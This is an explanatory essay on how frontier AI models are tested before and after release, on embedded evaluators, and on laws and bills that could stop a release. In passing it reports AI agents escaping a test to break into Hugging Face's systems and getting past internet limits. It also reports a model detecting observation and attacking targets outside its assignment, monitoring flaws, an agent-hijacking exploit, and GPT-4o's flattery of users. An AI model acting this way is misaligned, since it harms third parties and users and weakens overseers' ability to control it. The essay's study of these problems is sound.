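In-house teams measure a model's dangerous abilities and assess its safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Like the internal auditors that Raji and colleagues described, they can usually see more than outsiders, but they are judging their employer's product.

Outsiders can review how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. The Forum calls this confirmation. They can also use their own methods. If a developer reports that its model can't help beginners make a virus, one assessor might read the transcripts and check the scoring. Another might write new tasks, which could reveal an ability that the developer's tasks didn't test.

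Some outside testers are contractors. They may know more than the developer's staff about a subject such as biology or network security, but the developer is their customer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce do similar work, as does Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is secretly working against its developer. Their access has improved since 2022, when ARC did not receive the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and the final candidates for launch. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) also received the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes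 while working towards an answer. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post.

| Tester | Access | Funding | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Usually the widest, including training data, checkpoints and colleagues | The developer | The developer decides |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | A fee from the developer | Depends on the contract, which may require consent for confidential information |
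| Nonprofit or research group | From remote use of a nearly finished model to weeks inside the company | Largely charitable foundations; some accept fees or free computing | Its own conclusions, often after the developer has redacted or approved the text |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Taxpayers | Publishes some reports, but can't publish classified results |

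### Government testing since 2025

The American institute continued its testing after it became CAISI in June 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one exercise on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI used its early access to learn how the product was built, and attacked it after release. Its staff found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A tester who knew only ordinary software security might have concluded that the flaws were useless and stopped there.

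In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other parts of government can take part in the evaluations. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms.

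By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had still not released. That is far more than the handful of tests that the British and American institutes had described in 2024. The count doesn't measure how thorough each evaluation was or whether a developer changed anything as a result. CAISI also concentrates on threats to national security, so its approval wouldn't show that a chatbot gives safe medical advice.

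Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they depend on politicians. Shortly before the May agreements, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares to join the government. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The centre also lacked a permanent legal basis, and according to PBS News, its staff were later asked to report informally to the White House.

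The British institute has a further difficulty because the leading developers are American. A developer may be willing to let UK AISI test a model but face pressure from its own government not to. OpenAI had a voluntary agreement with UK AISI by 2025, and Microsoft announced one in May 2026, on the same day as its agreement with CAISI, according to Fox Business. Later that year, however, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

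### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to its staff, training and internal use of AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the most serious risks.

An incident in July 2026 made the idea much more prominent. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three people investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis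 to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

Over the same summer, METR and Redwood ran a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the arrangements. Each organisation sent one researcher, and the work lasted from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used its computers, which never left the building.

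METR and Redwood published findings from this pilot on 22 October. The researchers had found flaws in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

Anthropic made the first general promise in September. It said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Later that month, leaders of six companies, including these two, voluntarily pledged at the White House to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that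 such work had no uniform rules, which left evaluators with less power than the companies they were assessing.

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. By mid-October, it had also agreed to give a six-person team from METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag collected reactions from security firms. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the access but thought six people were far too few. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He argued that a small team with an employee's access would receive as many documents as an employee does and spend most of its time keeping up with them. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, because companies rarely volunteer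 for this kind of scrutiny.

Both points seem right. Six people with wide access can investigate a few questions much better than outsiders could before, but they can't vouch for the parts of the company they had no time to examine.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers and engineers involved. Each assessor gets the access that it and OpenAI agree it needs for its task.

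| Assessor | Task | Scale | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Yes |
| Goodfire | Use its tools to monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour | A group of its researchers inside OpenAI | Yes |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No |
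| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No |

METR can choose its priorities and design its own experiments within the training run. OpenAI had also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but the two hadn't settled its scope. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the first assessment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

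Apollo Research's arrangement is the best documented. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan to study subversion, meaning a model's attempt to undermine the measures that keep it, or a later model, under human control. Apollo will investigate whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning.

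Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Under the redaction rules thezvi quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company often ignored a certain alarm, and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo has to find proof in the records or leave the claim out. It can still report that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it makes a true account hard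 to publish if nobody wrote anything down.

The other assessors have different limits. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public. Goodfire plans to publish some findings but will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will have access to full reports and can talk to the evaluators directly. Information that OpenAI keeps from the public should therefore still reach some of the company's overseers.

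### Who controls the report?

Developers have good reason to want some control, because an evaluator who works inside one company could carry its secrets to a competitor, deliberately or not. Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators were discussing precautions, such as having staff watch the evaluators work, or barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

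A trade secret may also be important evidence. For example, details of how a company trained a model might explain why it learned to cheat, but competitors would want them too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October.

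Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

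METR's earlier work with OpenAI shows how much such terms can vary. In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR (2026) told readers whether it believed OpenAI had removed important information, without having to agree with OpenAI on a description of what was missing. METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. In the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected future evaluations to be more open.

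Other METR projects had different rules. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers shared their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could reveal. For a later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. Readers who don't know these terms can't tell whether a report mentions no problem because the evaluators found none or because the developer removed it. The right to disclose redactions lets evaluators warn readers that evidence is missing.

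### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's agreements give evaluators much more than remote access to a finished model, but less access than most employees have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Her count may be too low, since OpenAI's announcement also promises Transluce access to researchers. She also noted that none of the assessors would have access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

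Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team. Von Arx was mainly concerned about restricted access to staff, because conversations with them reveal problems an outsider wouldn't think to look for. An evaluator can request a document only if someone has mentioned it or it appears in a list.

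OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. thezvi welcomed the four projects but concluded that they didn't meet Altman's promise. He also observed that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, and that the company presented the programme as fulfilling its White House pledge without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

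The White House pledge required only independent assessments, so OpenAI may well be keeping it. "Employee-like access" is vague, and few employees of a large company can see everything. But short projects with approved contacts and no access to everyday messages are hard to describe as employee-like. METR had published a more precise standard in October, that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI hasn't promised evaluators that level of access in general.

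### The dismissal of three researchers

The dispute over access became more bitter when OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The three made their case publicly on 8 October, the week after they were dismissed.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni recalls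 hearing that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that it hadn't fired anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also described misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and later mentioned a further breach of trust. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

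Neither side has published enough evidence to establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even if that person also raised safety concerns. But if OpenAI never told the researchers exactly what they had done wrong, their former colleagues can't easily know what is safe to tell an evaluator. Some might say as little as possible, which would weaken embedded evaluation even if the dismissals were justified.

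In November, Balesni, Korbak and Wang all criticised the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They had inside knowledge of OpenAI's work with evaluators, but also a personal dispute with the company. The published restrictions on contact with staff independently support their criticism.

### Money and other ties

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on how embedded evaluation should work, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and that no AI developer own or govern them. They also ask that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

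These conditions allow a fixed fee, so OpenAI's payment to Apollo doesn't by itself breach them. Companies in other industries also routinely pay the accountants who audit their books. But an evaluator that needs the fee has a reason to please the customer, even if no contract ties the fee to the result.

Accenture is a harder case. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The partnership looks like the other significant business that the letter warns against. Accenture might lose much more than one evaluation fee if it wrote a harsh report. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding and access are still unsettled, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use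 their own money.

The Goodfire agreement raises a similar question. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A refusal might be a sign of independence, but a possible sale would still give Goodfire a much larger financial interest than a fee for a few months' work.

METR and Transluce aren't charging OpenAI, though they could accept credits for computing or for using its models. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman objects that payment isn't the only tie. He argues that many of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum grew on donations from effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophe from AI, and that people move between these organisations and the industry. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser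 at Transluce, and the head of another member organisation, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard for independence. The employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it or have a pending job offer from it. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but doesn't expressly forbid control by one. Rules about payment also can't stop an unpaid evaluator from wanting to be invited back.

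These are good reasons to want stricter rules. They show that evaluators have motives to be lenient, but not that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR took no payment for its assessment of Opus 5.5, and its work with Redwood exposed embarrassing weaknesses at OpenAI, even though OpenAI had given them access and could give it again. This is some evidence of independence in practice, but it is incomplete because the public can't compare the 61-page report OpenAI received with the summary it allowed METR and Redwood to publish.

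## Can a bad result stop a release?

A developer can find that its model is dangerous, report this in a system card and release the model the same day. Whether it is allowed to do so depends on its duties, and people often confuse four of them.

Suppose tests show that a new model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A duty to test requires the developer to run those tests, and a duty to publish requires it to tell the public or a regulator what it found. A duty to report incidents applies only later, if someone misuses the model or the model does damage by itself. A developer could meet all three duties and still release the model, because only a duty to withhold would keep it off the market.

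### Promises that companies can rewrite

The duty to withhold a model first appeared in the safety frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, sixteen of them at the Seoul summit.

A company can change a duty it has set for itself. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four risk ratings in its Preparedness Framework with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold needed safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical threshold also needed them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to check that any such change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk before making it, and to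 announce the change.

A promise to act on bad results also means less if testers have little time to find any. That same month, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, in the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its models, when it had once given them months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. UK AISI's tiered system allowed one to two weeks for automated tests alone, so these o3 testers could hardly have done more than automated tests.

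The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition for the shorter testing schedule, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both may be true. Automated tests save time, but they don't replace the slow exploration that turned up GPT-4's abilities after two months. No test result or incident led to the change.

In 2023 Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop, pledging to pause if safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced its policy with version 3.0, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it had dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy strengthened the company's duty to publish and relied more on published documents, including the risk reports that set out its safety argument.

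Competition probably caused this change too, because the new condition is about competitors and the change didn't follow a failed test. A serious argument for the condition is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the public may be no safer. But several leading developers are usually close together, so a promise to pause only when far ahead may never apply.

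Anthropic still chose to wait sometimes. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He didn't attribute the delay to a failed test, and nothing required the company to delay.

### Decisions on three OpenAI models

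In June 2026 the Trump administration cited security concerns in asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). That same month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its models. Neither step needed a new AI safety law.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved that level in cybersecurity for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra was that capable, and Reuters reported that it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

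Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking ability.

The test result therefore determined who could use Astra and for what, but it didn't stop the release. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could have released the model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. By 2026, a Critical rating meant OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. An incident in July also affected the schedule, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

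Other results for Astra were mixed. On one of OpenAI's tests of safe computer use, the share of runs in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model had begun to detect when testers were watching it. UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The Next Web reported on 28 September that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the institute's runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision to release was OpenAI's, and a cautious regulator might have given more weight to the institute's results.

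GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a bad result stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had stopped a release.

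The test result seems to have decided the matter, but OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Eight days before the report, an agent in a training run had got past restrictions on its internet access, and the company had then paused training of its most capable models. If the summer had been quieter, OpenAI might have accepted the same result and added a filter. The delay to the product line was also short, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, seven weeks after the report.

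### The law in December 2026

Most of the rules in force cover testing, publishing and reporting. A power to stop a release is much rarer.

| Measure | Status | Test | Publish | Report incidents | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Required for the most capable models, including adversarial tests | Results go mainly to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
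| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | As the company's own framework provides | Framework, and a report on each new model | Within 15 days | No separate duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As the company's own framework provides | Framework and transparency reports | Within 72 hours | No separate duty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | As in California, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Similar to California | Similar to California | No separate duty |
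| White House testing framework | Voluntary; finished in August 2026 | Up to 30 days' government access | None announced | None announced | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None announced | None announced | None |
| Australia's proposal | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Safety and security frameworks | "Rapidly" | Not among the six announced duties |
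| Leading bills in Congress | None has become law | Independent or government evaluation | Transparency rules | Mandatory reports in several bills | Several would let the government block a model |

The European Union has the strongest power in force. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and ask for further safeguards, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves.

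California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework includes a promise to withhold dangerous models, breaking that promise could be illegal. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking this law.

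California had considered going further with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. By late 2026 Newsom, about to leave office, was recommending that the state be able to order a model shut down in an emergency, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The proposals go to the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

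According to The Paypers, a trade publication, New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above that line, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. Illinois adds independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. These audits will check whether a developer complied with the law and followed its own rules, not whether its model is safe.

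The federal measures are voluntary. The testing framework covers hacking ability, and Stanciuc reported in August that talks on next steps had begun. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House and the companies set dates for the Accord on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January. Neither step requires a company to hold back a model that its auditor criticises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

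Australia plans a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties", but it hasn't settled the most important details. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists open questions, including which companies the law would cover, what independent evaluation would involve and how quickly companies would have to report incidents.

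### Bills that would let the government stop a model

| Proposal | Status in early December | Who would examine the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent organisations | A new regulator, by refusing approval |
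| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised since | Independent organisations | A new regulator |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, in most cases, until the developer follows its recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | No examination before release | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised changes | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

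*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improved. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Developers might have released several new generations of models by then.

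The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. As introduced, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The advocacy group ARI objected that this version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, and that it would override state laws at once while the federal system of checks would take years to build.

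MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and would let the developer go ahead if the NSA missed the deadline. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But if the agency is short of staff, a dangerous model could reach the public without a completed review.

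Anthropic's draft bill has the narrowest power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term danger of killing or badly injuring over 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a judge in Washington to halt the model, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

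Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. The bar on other agencies supports his argument, since the government had intervened against Anthropic's own models in June without going through a judge. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft after the backlash. On 30 November Amodei published an outline that included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

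Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still lack the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto on their own.

### Reports after something goes wrong

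A duty to report incidents begins only after something has gone wrong. These duties have grown alongside testing before release. California's 15-day reporting limit came into force in 2026, and New York will allow only 72 hours from 2027. Australia announced its plan on the day it published recommendations from a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

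The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill excludes incidents during red teaming or other structured tests, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required the developer to report it. This exception matters more as testing before release increases, because more powerful models then run in test environments.

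Companies may also report less if officials can use their reports against them. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended further legal limits on how the government can use what a company voluntarily discloses. The review of the health website intrusion suggested exploring similar protections, which might encourage companies to report near misses. But too much protection would let a careless developer avoid penalties by confessing quickly. The Australian government has accepted the review's recommendation but hasn't said what the protections would be.

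Incident reports can also improve the next round of testing, just as a complaint about a medicines chatbot can become a test question for the next version. California's law, SB 53, partly depends on this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check their claims.

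### Voluntary or binding?

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and regards AI as critical to global competition and the stock market. People who share his view fear that delays would cause the United States to lose its lead.

Voluntary commitments also suit an immature science of testing. The Carnegie report describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, whose most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. A law can't sensibly ban models that fail a test if nobody knows what a failing score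 should be. A company can still respond to an unexpected result within days, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Supporters of binding rules reply that companies can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, compares AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He argues that Congress failed the public by letting social media companies regulate themselves. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

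Some supporters also think rules would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He meant that customers will trust AI with more important work if developers can reliably stop it.

Developers that ask for rules have an interest in the outcome. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of their fears are genuine, but commercial interests also matter because cheaper Chinese models threaten their position. New York's revenue threshold at least spares smaller rivals the cost of complying, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

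Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think both sides are too lenient. They want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. They argue that testing can't make such a system safe if nobody can control it.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support part of each case. Companies held models back when no law required it, but Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, which no law prevented. Companies could withdraw outside testers' access just as easily. After the White House asked developers to wait for an American review, Anthropic didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to American organisations. A binding rule would make such changes harder, but it wouldn't supply the missing threshold.

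Several of the bills deal with this by letting an official decide whether a model is too dangerous. That official could act on worrying evidence before researchers agree on an exact score, but could also block a release for political reasons or approve a dangerous model to please the company. Anthropic's draft would put a judge between the official and the company, which would protect against abuse but make an emergency order slower and harder to get.

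## What have tests before release missed?

Even an official with the power to block a dangerous model can use that power only if someone finds the danger in time. Tests before release have missed serious problems for three main reasons. Sometimes nobody tested for the problem. Sometimes a model behaved differently in real use than in the test. And sometimes the harm happened before the release tests, in some cases during testing itself.

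### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice.

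The problem came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

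OpenAI tested the combined model before launch in several ways:

- **Automated tests** measured skills such as maths and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** mostly covered harm by malicious users, plus the model's answers on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy.
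- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. None of them named sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. They seemed to like it.

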